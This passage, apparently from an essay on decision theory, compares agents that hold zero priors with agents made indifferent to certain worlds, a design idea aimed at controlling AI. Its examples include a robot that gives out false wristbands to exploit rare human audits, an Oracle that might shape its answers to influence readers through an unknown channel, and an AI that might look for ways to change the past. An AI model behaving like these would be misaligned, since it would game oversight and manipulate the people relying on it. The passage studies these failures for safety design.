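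Easwaran gives a more realistic example than an infinitely thin dart. Measurements have narrowed a physical constant to a range, and the constant presumably has an exact value within it. A physicist can't rule out any value in the range, but can divide the range into a thousand intervals and consider them about equally likely. Each exact value then has a probability of at most about a thousandth. If the physicist uses a million intervals instead, the limit falls to about a millionth.

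### Would an infinitely small credence help?

To address this problem, Lewis and Skyrms suggested that a credence could be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to extend the ordinary numbers to a consistent system, called the hyperreals, that includes infinitesimals.

An infinitesimal prior would not help in the valve example, however. A reading that the agent expected with probability 0.01 can multiply the prior on W by at most 100, and a hundred times an infinitesimal is still an infinitesimal. The cautious agent could change its mind because its prior, one in a million, was an ordinary number. Easwaran points out that, in general, an infinitesimal prior can grow to an ordinary size only if the agent learns something whose probability was also infinitesimal or zero.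 Lewis and Skyrms therefore can't use infinitesimals to avoid the stubbornness they criticized.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not save regularity for endless coin tosses either. Imagine two fair coins. Someone tosses the first once every second, starting at second 1, and tosses the second in the same way, starting at second 2. Neither series ever ends. Let A be the event that the first coin always lands heads, B the event that the second coin always lands heads, and C the event that the first coin lands heads on every toss from second 2 onwards. Williamson reasons as follows:

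1. A and B each require heads on every toss of an endless series, and the two series differ only in when they start. So P(A) = P(B).
2. B and C each require heads at exactly the same seconds, just with different coins. So P(B) = P(C).
3. A happens if C happens and the first coin also lands heads at second 1. So P(A) = ½ × P(C).

It follows that P(A) = ½ × P(A), which is true only if P(A) is zero. Infinitesimals obey the same rules of arithmetic, so allowing them makes no difference.

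The argument depends on the first two steps. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that Williamson is mistaken, and that with infinitesimal probabilities a basic property of shifts in such series fails, not regularity. Anyone who accepts this reply must also accept the strange but not contradictory result that two endless series of fair tosses can have different probabilities of landing all heads, even though they differ only in when they start or which coin is used.

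Easwaran thinks infinitesimals create the difficulty by making too many distinctions. If A has any positive probability, C must be twice as probable, and B must differ from at least one of them. He would give all three events probability zero and compare them in another way. C counts as more likely than A because C is true whenever A is true and in some other cases. No such relation holds between B and either of the others, so B is neither more nor less likely than they are. This also lets him distinguish a dart hitting the center, which has probability zero, from a contradiction. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to this method and to similar ones by Hájek and de Finetti. He accepts that these methods rank possible events above impossible ones but says they give wrong results in other cases.

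Easwaran also argues that no physical agent could have infinitesimal credences in ordinary claims. He assumes that ordinary numbers can describe the whole physical world and that an agent's credences depend on physical facts in a way that is not extraordinarily complex. If an agent had infinitesimal credences, there would then have to be a function from ordinary numbers to particular infinitesimals. But without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain infinite sets of selections exist without specifying how to make them, we can't prove that any such function exists. Easwaran admits that his assumptions about physics and the mind are open to dispute, but insists that a principle about rational belief should not settle them.

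Hájek objects that infinitesimals only postpone the problem. Suppose the dart lands on a line that has a point for every hyperreal number between 0 and 1, so that some points are only infinitesimally far apart. The exact point it hits lies inside an interval of every infinitesimal width. If the probability of hitting an interval is its width, the point's probability must be smaller than every infinitesimal, so it must again be zero. A defender of regularity could introduce still smaller numbers, but an opponent could then add more points to the line. According to Hájek, a theorem in Pruss's *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (2012) guarantees that the opponent can always succeed. If the possibilities sufficiently outnumber the values a probability can take, some possibility must get zero.

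### Improvements that make no difference

Zeros of this kind also cause problems for decision theory. Hájek imagines a choice between nothing and a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands on exactly 1/2. Both options have an expected value of zero. But the dominance principle favours an option that is at least as good as the alternative in every case and better in some, so it favours the ticket. Hájek would take the ticket, and he regards the case as a counterexample to the usual interpretation of expected utility theory.

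In the theory of the statistician L. J. Savage, every single state has probability zero, where a state is a complete description of how things might be. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) states his theorem that an agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms maximizes expected utility using a nonatomic probability measure. Under a nonatomic measure, any event with positive probability can be split into smaller events that also have positive probability. A single state can't be split, so it must have probability zero, which in this theory makes it a null event.

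Improving an act's outcome in only a finite number of states therefore leaves its expected utility unchanged. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a 2026 online post, reports that even improving the outcome in every state of an event with positive probability can leave the act's expected utility unchanged.

For example, suppose there is one state for each whole number. One act gives a utility of 0 in every state. A second act gives 1 in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, 1/3 in state 3, and so on. For any number k, the first k states together have probability zero, and the second act gives less than 1/k in all the others. Its expected utility is therefore less than 1/k for every k, so it must be 0, even though the second act is better than the first in every state. This result depends on the improvements approaching zero. If the second act gave at least 0.01 in every state,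 its expected utility would be at least 0.01.

The example also requires that infinitely many states, each with probability zero, have probability 1 together. Savage's axioms permit this because they require probabilities to add up only over finitely many events. Most mathematicians use a stronger rule, countable additivity, under which the probabilities must also add up over an endless list of separate events. If we adopt it and give up Savage's demand that every set of states have a probability, an act that is better throughout an event with positive probability always has a higher expected utility. The post presents this as a real loss for anyone who wanted a theory that covers every conceivable act. (For larger sets of states, the result also needs an extra assumption about sets, the axiom of constructibility.)

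Even with countable additivity, improvements that affect only a null event never change an act's expected utility. An agent that wants Hájek's ticket therefore needs a further rule for breaking ties, such as choosing an option that can't be worse and may be better. That rule would not make the zero-prior agent accept a free ticket on W, since the agent is certain that the ticket won't pay. Savage's axioms don't require the agent to give W a prior of zero. "The valve was open" covers infinitely many states, and an agent can satisfy all the axioms while giving W as a whole a probability of 0.1.

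### Which zeros are harmless?

The zeros that regularity cannot avoid are mostly harmless, because the agent can still become confident that the truth is very close to a value she gives zero credence. If the person from earlier, who spreads her credence evenly over all the possible biases of a coin, sees 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, her credence that the bias is between 0.49 and 0.51 rises from 0.02 to about 0.95. Her credence that the bias is exactly 0.5 stays at zero, but she will predict the next toss as well as someone who is sure the bias is 0.5.

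This zero becomes a problem if she wants to know whether the coin is exactly fair. A scientist may similarly want to know whether the exponent in a law of nature is exactly 2, because a theory predicts that value. The remedy is to give the special value a positive credence of its own. If she starts with credence 0.5 in exact fairness and spreads the other half over all the biases, the same 10,000 tosses raise her credence in exact fairness to about 0.99. She still gives zero to infinitely many biases, but she has no particular reason to ask about any of them. Pruss (2021) takes a related view in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*. He thinks that endless coin tosses and perfectly continuous spinners don't arise in scientific practice, and that we can keep ordinary probabilities for the cases that do arise if we choose them to preserve "enough" regularity.

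A zero on W is different because there is no claim close to "the valve was open" that the agent could learn instead. The harm depends on what evidence the agent can get. If it can read only the gauges, the cautious agent would not come to believe W either, and the zero matters only for decisions with high enough stakes. If it can also look into a tank, the zero prevents it from learning W, even though the same evidence would convince the cautious agent.

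Zeros can also occur in an agent's likelihoods, where they are easier to overlook. The ordinary agent has one, because it assumes that a gauge never shows "closed" when the valve was open. A single "closed" reading therefore lowers its credence in W from 0.1 to exactly zero, and from then on it is a zero-prior agent. If three other gauges then show "open", it will conclude that all three are stuck (leaving tampering aside). Suppose it had instead assumed a probability of 0.001 that a gauge shows "closed" when the valve was open. The first reading would have lowered its credence in W to about 0.0001, and the three "open" readings would then have raised it to 0.99.

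## How does an agent act that does not care what happens in a world?

The indifferent agent has the same credences as the ordinary agent, but it assigns the same utility, c, to every world in which the valve was open, whether the basement is flooded or dry. If the valve was closed, it has the same concerns as anyone else.

Not caring what happens in a world goes much further than not minding whether the valve was open. Someone may not care which team wins tonight's match but still care whether a thief takes their car if the visitors win. An agent indifferent to every world in which the visitors win would lock its car only to protect it in the worlds in which they lose.

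A commenter on the online forum LessWrong claimed that an indifferent agent is no different from one with a false belief, because expected utility theory does not distinguish a high probability from a high value. An agent that sees proof of something it considers impossible will assume that its senses are at fault. An indifferent agent that sees it is in a world it doesn't care about will act on the tiny chance that its senses are at fault.

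The two agents still believe different things, but the commenter is right about how they act under certain conditions, which the valve example meets.

### A choice after one reading

Suppose the gauge shows "open" and each agent has time for only one job. Shutting off the water supply is worth 100 if the valve was open and 0 otherwise. Repairing the gauge is worth 5 if the valve was closed and the gauge is stuck, and 0 otherwise. For the indifferent agent, both jobs are instead worth the same amount, c, if the valve was open. We leave out test signals and tampering for now.

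| Agent | Credence in W | Shut off the supply | Repair the gauge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.917 | 0.917 × 100 = 91.7 | 0.083 × 5 = 0.41 | shut off |
| zero-prior | 0 | 0 | 1 × 5 = 5 | repair |
| indifferent | 0.917 | 0.917 × c | 0.917 × c + 0.41 | repair |

The indifferent agent correctly judges that there is a 92% chance the valve was open, but it still repairs the gauge. Both of its expected utilities include 0.917 × c, so that term doesn't affect the choice, whatever the value of c. The remaining terms are 0.41 for repairing the gauge and 0 for the alternative, and an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the better option however small the margin is.

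The zero-prior agent and the indifferent agent also both decline to investigate. Suppose that, before choosing a job, each agent can give up 0.1 units of utility to learn for certain whether the valve was open at noon. The ordinary agent accepts because it can then repair the gauge if the valve was closed, which adds 0.41 to its expected utility. The zero-prior agent refuses because it is sure it already knows the answer. The indifferent agent doesn't know the answer, but it refuses too. If the valve was open, nothing it learns can help, and if the valve was closed, it was going to repair the gauge anyway.

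The same happens as evidence builds up. In the earlier example with several gauges and a possible saboteur, the indifferent agent's credence in W is 0.999 after three "open" readings. Its credence that the valve was closed and a saboteur was at work is only 0.0009, but that is 99% of its remaining credence in a closed valve, so it acts as if it were 99% sure of a saboteur. It will question the staff and change the locks, as the zero-prior agent would, though it thinks this is almost certainly pointless.

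### Why the two agents choose alike

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour effective disbelief, which means acting as if an event could never happen, whatever probability the agent assigns to it. In their introductory example, an agent that is certain a coin will land tails would bet on tails at any odds. An agent that thinks the coin may well land heads, but receives the same fixed reward whenever it does, would also bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet would not change its reward.

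For example, suppose the coin is fair and a bet wins $1 on tails and loses $1,000,000 on heads. An ordinary agent that values only money expects to lose $499,999.50, so it declines. The agent that is certain of tails expects to win $1, so it bets. The indifferent agent assigns the same value, c, to every outcome on heads. It expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × c if it bets and 0.5 × c if it doesn't, so it also bets, knowing that it has an even chance of losing a million dollars.

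The general proof compares how the two agents value a plan, a, which lays down what to do after each possible observation. Let E be the evidence so far, h a complete course of events, and R(h) the utility that an agent with normal concerns gives to it. The proof has three steps:

1. The zero-prior agent has the credences that the ordinary agent would have after ruling out W. (In the valve example, the ordinary agent's credences of 0.891 and 0.009 in the two closed rows, divided by 0.9, give 0.99 and 0.01.) Its expected utility for the plan is therefore V₀(a) = [the sum of R(h) × P(h and not-W|E, a) over all h] / P(not-W|E).
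2. The indifferent agent keeps the ordinary credences but gets c in every W-world. Its expected utility for the plan is V₁(a) = c × P(W|E) + [the sum of R(h) × P(h and not-W|E, a) over all h].
3. The sum in brackets is the same in both formulas, so V₁(a) = c × P(W|E) + P(not-W|E) × V₀(a).

The indifferent agent's value for a plan is the zero-prior agent's value multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Neither number depends on the plan, so the two agents rank all plans in the same order. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two days was warmer. In the table above, the zero-prior agent's 5 becomes 0.083 × 5 + 0.917 × c for the indifferent agent.

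This is Theorem 13 in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper. It compares entire plans, so it covers decisions about which evidence to collect as well as final choices such as the repair.

The proof requires W to be unriggable. Armstrong and O'Rourke define an event as unriggable if, after any sequence of observations and actions, its probability is the same whichever policy the agent follows from then on. The valve's position at noon is unriggable because the agents arrive later. Reading a gauge changes an agent's credence in W but doesn't rig it. Before the reading, the ordinary agent expects its credence to become 0.917 with probability 0.109 and 0 with probability 0.891, which averages to its present credence of 0.1. If a plan could change the probability of W, then c × P(W|E) would differ from plan to plan, and the size of c would affect how the agent compares plans.

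The paper also assumes that the agent knows and uses the true probabilities. If the agent's estimates are wrong, designers have to define the constant reward using those estimates, because the agent will calculate with them. For our comparison, the two agents must agree about everything except W. If the zero-prior agent thought gauges almost never stick and blamed test signals instead, it might leave the gauge alone while the indifferent agent repaired it.

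Finally, P(not-W|E) must be positive. It can be as small as we like, since shrinking it reduces all the differences between plans by the same factor and so leaves their ranking unchanged. If it is zero, as with the infallible gauges, the indifferent agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

### Trading probability against utility

Effective disbelief is the extreme case of a more general trade between probability and utility. Armstrong sets this out in the post *Utility vs Probability*, for an event X that an AI can't affect and two acts, α and ω. The expected advantage of α over ω is

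P(X) × [u(α|X) − u(ω|X)] + P(not-X) × [u(α|not-X) − u(ω|not-X)],

where u(α|X) is the expected utility of α if X happens. Doubling all the utilities in X-worlds doubles the first part of this sum. Doubling the odds on X instead has the same effect, except that both parts must then be divided by 2 × P(X) + P(not-X) to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which act comes out ahead. We could use any other factor in place of 2, and a factor of zero turns the ordinary agent into the indifferent one.

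In the valve example, an agent's choice changes as it approaches indifference to W-worlds. If it cares about them a hundredth as much as the ordinary agent does, then after an "open" reading, shutting off the supply is worth 0.92 to it and repairing the gauge 0.41, so it still shuts off the supply. If it cares a thousandth as much, shutting off the supply is worth only 0.09, so it repairs the gauge. The ordinary agent would also repair the gauge if we divided its odds on W by a thousand, from 11.1 to 0.0111. Its credence in W would then be 0.011, so shutting off the supply would be worth 1.1 and repairing the gauge 4.9. The repair would be worth 4.5 times as much as shutting off the supply, the same ratio as for the agent that cares a thousandth as much.

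A reader of the post had worked out a similar idea and described it formally in a comment. In the reader's model, an agent chooses between two acts after seeing some evidence. Its choice depends only on one number for each possible world. This number is the world's prior probability multiplied by how much better one act is than the other in that world. Evidence multiplies each number by a likelihood. For W-worlds the number is zero for both agents. The zero-prior agent gives those worlds a probability of zero, even though one act is much better there, and the indifferent agent gives them a positive probability but considers the two acts equally good. Multiplying zero by a likelihood still gives zero, so evidence for W doesn't change either agent's choice.

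The comment also asks when a change in beliefs can stand in for a change in utilities. Changing the utilities of an agent with ordinary credences can make it act like the zero-prior agent, but no change in utilities could make the zero-prior agent act like the ordinary one, since zero times any advantage is still zero. Some changes in utilities also have no counterpart in beliefs. A vandal who hopes for a flood thinks that, if the valve was open, shutting off the supply is worse than doing nothing. The ordinary agent thinks it is better, and a different credence in W could make this preference weaker or stronger but never reverse it. When another reader asked whether we could describe any agent with different goals as having the right goals and false beliefs, Armstrong replied that it would be hard to translate a maximizer of some complex utility into a minimizer of it without redefining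 the entire universe.

People sometimes like to make this trade in everyday life. In a discussion under *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, somebody with an idea for a company would be more comfortable believing in a 90% chance of making $1 billion than in a 10% chance of making $9 billion, though both have an expected value of $900 million. Another participant objected that the 90% chance is far more attractive, because money beyond the first $10 million or so adds very little. The objection is correct for dollars, but the trade works if we measure the outcomes in utility.

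### The robot with the wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate effective disbelief with a robot at a concert venue. At the entrance, the robot decides who gets a wristband marking them as an adult. It later works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone who doesn't. Half of the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult with probability 2/3. The robot loses 1 point each time it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of visitors at random, corrects any wrong wristband and deducts 1 point from the robot for the mistake.

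The robot's best policy is to give everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This earns 0.99 points per visitor on average, compared with 0.50 for judging by appearance. The 1% chance of a fine is far too small to deter it.

One solution is to give the robot a constant reward for every visitor the human does not check. The robot still knows that a check is unlikely, but it now chooses as if there will always be one. If a check is certain, giving a wristband to an adult earns 1 point at the bar, and giving one to a minor loses 1 point. Withholding it earns 0 in both cases, because the fine for refusing an adult cancels the point from the drink the adult later buys. Giving a wristband to someone who looks like an adult therefore earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point on average, and giving one to someone who looks like a minor loses 1/3. The robot gives wristbands, and later drinks,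 only to people it believes to be adults.

The robot will still serve minors who look older than they are, since it has no easy way to identify them. But it no longer gains by handing out wristbands it expects to be wrong, and the venue doesn't have to hire more people to check. The example works because the human checks people at random, so the robot can't make a check more or less likely.

### What goes with a closed valve

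If the two agents act alike, it isn't obvious why a designer should prefer indifference to a false belief. Armstrong considers false beliefs dangerous in an AI, partly because they may not be stable. In the comments on *Utility vs Probability*, a reader repeatedly asked him for one case in which the two methods lead to different behaviour, and he did not give one. He admitted that changing the utilities felt safer to him because every suggestion he had heard for planting false beliefs seemed to fail. He later added that a designer who changes one probability must adjust all the related ones, whereas a change in utilities is automatically consistent. A commenter replied that multiplying the probability of every X-world by the same number is also consistent, and is equivalent both to observing evidence for X and to Armstrong's own method.

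As a side effect of this consistency, an agent that acts as if W were false also acts as if anything positively correlated with W were less likely. Suppose that a maintenance crew was on site at noon with probability 0.5, and that W has probability 0.18 if the crew was there and 0.02 if it wasn't. The overall probability of W is still 0.1. The probability that the valve was closed is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 with the crew there and 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 without it, counting the probability of the crew's presence or absence in each case. Given a closed valve, the probability that the crew was there is therefore 0.41 / 0.90 = 0.456, down from 0.5.

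The indifferent agent believes the probability of a crew is 0.5 but acts as if it were 0.456. The zero-prior agent believes it is 0.456, provided its other credences match those the ordinary agent would have given a closed valve. The gap is small because even a crew usually left the valve closed. If W had probability 0.9 with a crew and 0.1 without, the indifferent agent would still believe 0.5 but would act on 0.1.

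An "open" reading makes the distortion much worse. The ordinary agent concludes that the valve was probably open, and so that a crew was probably there to open it. Its credence in the crew rises to 0.863. But if the valve is closed, an "open" reading can only come from a stuck gauge, which is equally likely with or without a crew, so the other two agents go on acting as if the probability were 0.456. Suppose that searching the site costs 10 and is worth 21 if the crew was there. The ordinary agent values the search at 10.5 before the reading and 18.1 after it, so it would search at either time. The zero-prior agent values the search at 9.6 both times and would not search, and neither would the indifferent agent.

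In *An Oracle standard trick*, Armstrong recommends making an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, act as if nobody will ever read its message, so that it has no reason to manipulate people through what it writes. This won't work for an Oracle whose accuracy depends on how a reader reacts. For that case, he suggests isolating the first reader and making the Oracle act as if a nuclear bomb will go off before that person can talk to anyone else. One commenter asked whether this would affect the Oracle's reasoning about other questions, since some answers depend on how likely a nuclear explosion is. Armstrong replied that the Oracle has no inaccurate beliefs, and that he had always been careful to write "act as if it believed" and never "believed".

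His reply is accurate about the Oracle's beliefs, but giving an answer is an act. Suppose someone asks the Oracle whether the city will have electricity tomorrow, and it earns a reward for being right only in worlds where the bomb goes off. The Oracle may be almost certain that the lights will stay on, but it maximizes its expected reward by answering "no". The theorem that makes the precaution work also implies that the Oracle will answer as if it expected the bomb to go off.

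Another participant objected to separating beliefs from actions at all, and predicted that an agent that cared only about miracles would become catatonic. That would happen only if the agent were certain that no miracle had occurred. Otherwise it would have a reason to act for the worlds that contain one, however improbable. Armstrong also argued that the change has a practical advantage because it is part of what the AI values. He thinks an AI that improves itself is much more likely to preserve its values than an odd feature that designers wired into how it makes decisions.

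### Choosing a random event

Armstrong would avoid the distortion by choosing the event carefully. He would pass the Oracle's message through a random process that has a tiny chance of erasing it. The Oracle gets a constant utility in every world where the message survives, so it acts as if the process will erase the message. A bomb has causes, so a world in which one is about to go off probably differs from ours in many other ways. But erasure by random noise doesn't depend on the earlier state of the world, so the Oracle can act as if it will happen without acting as if anything else about the past or present were different.

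We can apply the same idea to the valve. Suppose it opens only on command, and the command line contains a device that blocks all signals at noon with probability 0.001, independently of the crew, the gauge and any command. The designers want an agent that acts as if the valve was closed, so they give it a constant utility in every world where the device did not block the line, including worlds where the valve stayed closed because nobody sent a command. Those worlds caused the distortion because they are more common when there is no crew, and the agent now ignores them too. The table shows what probability of a crew each agent acts on.

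| Agent | Before the reading | After an "open" reading |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.5 | 0.863 |
| acts as if the valve was closed | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| acts as if the device blocked the line | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent that acts as if the device blocked the line values the search at 0.5 × 21 = 10.5, so it pays for the search, as the ordinary agent does. The low probability of a blockage makes every difference between plans a thousand times smaller but doesn't change their order. However, the remedy restores only the agent's original estimate of the chance of a crew. The agent still can't use the "open" reading as evidence of a crew, because if the device blocked the line, the reading comes from a stuck gauge. If finding the crew were worth only 15, the ordinary agent would value the search at 12.9 after the reading and pay for it, while this agent would value it at 7.5 and refuse.

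Using a random event also doesn't help when the event's own consequences affect what is being predicted. A commenter on *An Oracle standard trick* imagined companies that use an Oracle's forecasts to make business decisions. If the Oracle acts as if nobody will read its next message, it will describe a world that has suddenly lost its best source of predictions, with traders and companies in confusion. Its users want a forecast for the world in which they read it, and the commenter expected the answers to become less accurate the more useful the Oracle had been.

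## When do the zero-prior agent and the indifferent agent act differently?

Both agents repaired the gauge because neither could change the valve's position at noon. Suppose instead that at eleven in the morning each agent can pull a lever that raises the probability of an open valve at noon from 0.1 to 0.9. A closed valve has utility 5 for both agents, and the indifferent agent gives an open valve utility c. Its expected utility is therefore 0.9 × c + 0.1 × 5 if it pulls the lever and 0.1 × c + 0.9 × 5 if it doesn't.

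| Value of c | Pull the lever | Leave it alone | Indifferent agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5.5 | pull |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | no preference |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | leave |

The size of c made no difference after noon, but now it determines the choice, because the advantage of pulling the lever is 0.8 × (c − 5). An agent can be indifferent to what happens in a world and still care whether that world comes about. For example, someone with a fixed pension may not mind how her old firm does after she retires, but still care a great deal about when she retires.

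The zero-prior agent is certain the valve will be closed at noon whatever it does, so both options are worth 5 to it, and it would pull the lever for any reward, however small. The indifferent agent with c = 0 would want a reward of more than 40 to pull the lever, since the reward counts for it only if the valve stays closed. A reader of the post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* imagined a case like the zero-prior agent's, in which designers convince an AI that people will never destroy it. The AI might hand everyone a copy of its off switch, because people would be slightly happier if they felt in control.

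### Can the designers choose a harmless constant?

Setting c to 5 removes the incentive only while a closed valve is worth exactly 5. If the agent finds a way to make a closed valve worth 7, leaving the lever alone is worth 6.8 and pulling it is worth 5.2, so the agent now prefers the valve closed.

The designers could revise c as news arrives, but Armstrong warned in the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation* that others can exploit an agent whose utility function keeps changing. Suppose c is 10 at nine o'clock and 0 at ten. The agent would pay 1 at nine to have the lever pulled and another 1 at ten to have it pushed back, so it would have spent 2 to leave the lever where it started. Armstrong expected an AI that improves itself to remove this weakness. A reader replied that the function need not change, because one fixed rule could tie the utility of one outcome to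 the expected utility of the other.

Another solution is to change the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a "policy counterfactual", which asks whether an event would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. Here, the agent would get c if the valve would have been open at noon without its interference, and would have its normal concerns otherwise. The probability that the valve would have been open is 0.1 whatever the agent does. Suppose that the agent normally gives an open valve 0, and that the lever never closes a valve that would have been open anyway. Leaving the lever alone is then worth 0.1 × c + 4.5, and pulling it is worth 0.1 × c + 0.5, so c no longer affects the choice. But this agent is indifferent to a different set of worlds, and usually does care about the flood if it opens the valve itself.

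Indifference may not be entirely safe even when the event is in the past. In the comments on *JFK was not assassinated*, a reader considered an AI that assigns the same utility to every world where somebody killed Kennedy. Given the evidence, the worlds it still cares about require either a nearly perfect conspiracy or some way of changing the past. Both are extremely improbable, so the AI might start looking for a way to change the past.

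Suppose that c = 0, a closed valve is worth 5, and the indifferent agent gives a one-in-a-million chance to some unknown physics that would let it close the valve retroactively. Searching for that physics would waste time worth 1 if the valve was closed anyway. After one "open" reading, searching would lose 0.083 in expected utility and gain about 0.000005, so the agent repairs the gauge. But if further evidence reduces its credence in a closed valve to less than about 1 in 200,000, searching becomes worthwhile. The zero-prior agent would never search, because it thinks the valve was already closed. With c = 10, the indifferent agent wouldn't search either, because it would rather the valve had been open.

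W must therefore be unriggable in the agent's own model of the world, including the possibilities its designers would dismiss as absurd.

### When the evidence leaves no doubt

Suppose noon has passed, nobody can change the past, and the gauge is never wrong. After an "open" reading, the indifferent agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another, so what it does next depends on how its designers made it break ties. It might stand still or pick a job at random.

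The formula for the zero-prior agent's expected utility divides by P(not-W|E), which is now zero, and the numerator is zero too. The agent therefore can't rank its plans without one of the repairs for undefined posteriors. With a repair, it may do something that the indifferent agent has no reason to do. If its fallback beliefs give 0.6 to an open valve and 0.4 to a stuck gauge, shutting off the supply is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 to it and repairing the gauge is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2. Because it already cared about floods, the change in belief is enough to make it shut off the supply.

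Changing an agent's utility can also lead to a division by zero. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI that corrects its utilities using the average utility of the worlds in which a random event has a certain outcome. If the AI works out beforehand that this outcome is impossible, the correction involves 0/0. Armstrong therefore recommends an event such as a quantum measurement, whose probability should stay constant. A fixed c avoids this division.

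If the agent retains any doubt, the proof that the two agents choose alike still applies, but rounding may prevent a real machine from choosing as the proof predicts. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Suppose c is 10, faults are independent and nobody tampers with the gauges. After nine "open" readings, the indifferent agent's credence in a closed valve is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸, so a job worth 5 if the valve was closed adds about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to its expected utility. When the machine adds this to 10, the result is still 10, so the agent computes the same expected utility whether or not it does the job. The zero-prior agent avoids this problem because it values the job at the full 5. Setting c to 0 would also solve the problem.

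### When some costs still count

So far, the indifferent agent has treated everything in a W-world as equally good, including its own expenses. Now suppose that if the valve was open, it doesn't care about floods or gauges but still cares about its expenses. The table gives the value of repairing the gauge after one "open" reading, compared with doing nothing.

| Cost of the repair | Zero-prior agent | Indifferent agent, cost counts only if the valve was closed | Partly indifferent agent, cost always counts |
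|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | −1.59 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.08 | −5.59 |

At a cost of 2, the zero-prior agent and the fully indifferent agent still repair the gauge, but the partly indifferent agent does not. The repair matters to the partly indifferent agent only if the valve is closed, which it considers just 8% likely, but it would bear the cost either way. The zero-prior agent accepts any cost below 5, while the partly indifferent agent accepts only a cost below 0.41, which is 5 times its credence in a closed valve.

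This limit falls as the evidence for W grows. In the example with a possible saboteur, the credence in a closed valve is about 0.0009 after three "open" readings, so the partly indifferent agent would give up at most 0.0045 for a job worth 5. The fully indifferent agent would give up almost 5 and keep looking for a saboteur it doesn't believe in. A designer can prevent this waste by making the agent count what it gives up whether or not W is true, but the agent will then stop acting as if W were false when the evidence for W becomes strong.

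A designer can also multiply all the utilities in certain worlds by some factor instead of making them constant. Armstrong argued in the comments on *JFK was not assassinated* that this matches a change in the prior only when the factor is zero. His example is an AI with a prior of 2/3 on heads for a fair coin. As it studies the coin, its credence moves to 1/2. If the designers instead double its reward whenever the coin lands heads, it will act as if the probability were 2/3 however much it learns.

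Suppose an agent estimates the chance of heads as (heads seen + 2) / (tosses seen + 3), which is 2/3 at the start. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, its estimate is 0.5005. It would refuse a bet on the next toss that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.5 on tails, because the expected value is about −0.25. The agent with doubled rewards also thinks the chance is about 1/2, but it values the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 and accepts.

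Armstrong's conclusion is too strong, however, because it holds only for some ways of changing the prior. In this example, the 2/3 comes from a belief about the coin's bias, which the agent can revise by observing tosses. If the designers had instead doubled the prior weight of every world in which one particular toss lands heads, studying the coin could not undo the doubling. The agent would keep acting as if that toss had a 2/3 chance of landing heads, exactly as it would with doubled rewards.

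### Do false beliefs spread?

When the LessWrong commenter claimed that indifference is no different from a false belief, Armstrong worried that a false belief might spread to the agent's other beliefs or lead to contradictions, such as being certain of A and certain of B but not certain that both are true. The reply was that an ideal reasoner would be fine. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simpler ones, still works if we set one prior to zero. No real machine can carry it out, but a real machine's beliefs would only roughly follow Bayes' theorem even without the zero prior.

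The reply is right that a zero prior doesn't lead an ideal reasoner into contradictions. If A and B both have probability 1, then "A and B" also has probability 1, because it is false only if A or B is false, and each of those has probability zero. Giving a hypothesis zero probability and rescaling the rest keeps the credences consistent.

Consistency requires a false belief to spread to an agent's other beliefs. The zero-prior agent has to conclude from an "open" reading that the gauge is stuck or that something else went wrong. The reader who suggested convincing an AI that nothing would destroy it noticed that the AI might also infer that no meteor will hit the Earth.

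The Kennedy agent ends up wrong about the past but not about the future. Armstrong wants the opposite for an Oracle, whose disbelief that it will have a reader should change its view of the future but not of the past. He admits in *JFK was not assassinated* that his noisy process will fail if the Oracle can see through the noise and concludes that something about the past must have been different.

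The indifferent agent's behaviour can show the same spread, as it did with the maintenance crew. A reader raised this case with Armstrong. Suppose an Oracle cares only about worlds in which noise erased its message, and it then sees people acting on the message. In the worlds it cares about, this can happen only if the message got out some other way, perhaps through an unknown channel. The Oracle will therefore act as if there were such a channel, and may word its next message to influence people through it. Armstrong agreed, but stressed that the Oracle behaves as intended until it sees such evidence, because a hidden channel is very unlikely beforehand.

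The worry about contradictions is more serious for real reasoners than the reply suggests. Suppose that designers set an agent's credence in "the valve was closed" to 1, but the part of the agent that assesses gauges doesn't take this into account. After an "open" reading, with test signals and tampering ruled out, the agent is certain that the valve was closed and 99% sure that the gauge works. It would pay $100 for a ticket that returns $100 if the valve was closed, and $99 for one that returns $100 if the gauge works. At most one of the tickets can pay, so the agent loses at least $99. All real reasoners make mistakes, as the reply notes, but evidence can't correct a fixed credence of 1 the way it can correct an ordinary mistake. The agent's other credences have to adjust instead, and an imperfect reasoner may not adjust them all. The indifferent agent has no fixed credence that could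 conflict with its gauge readings.

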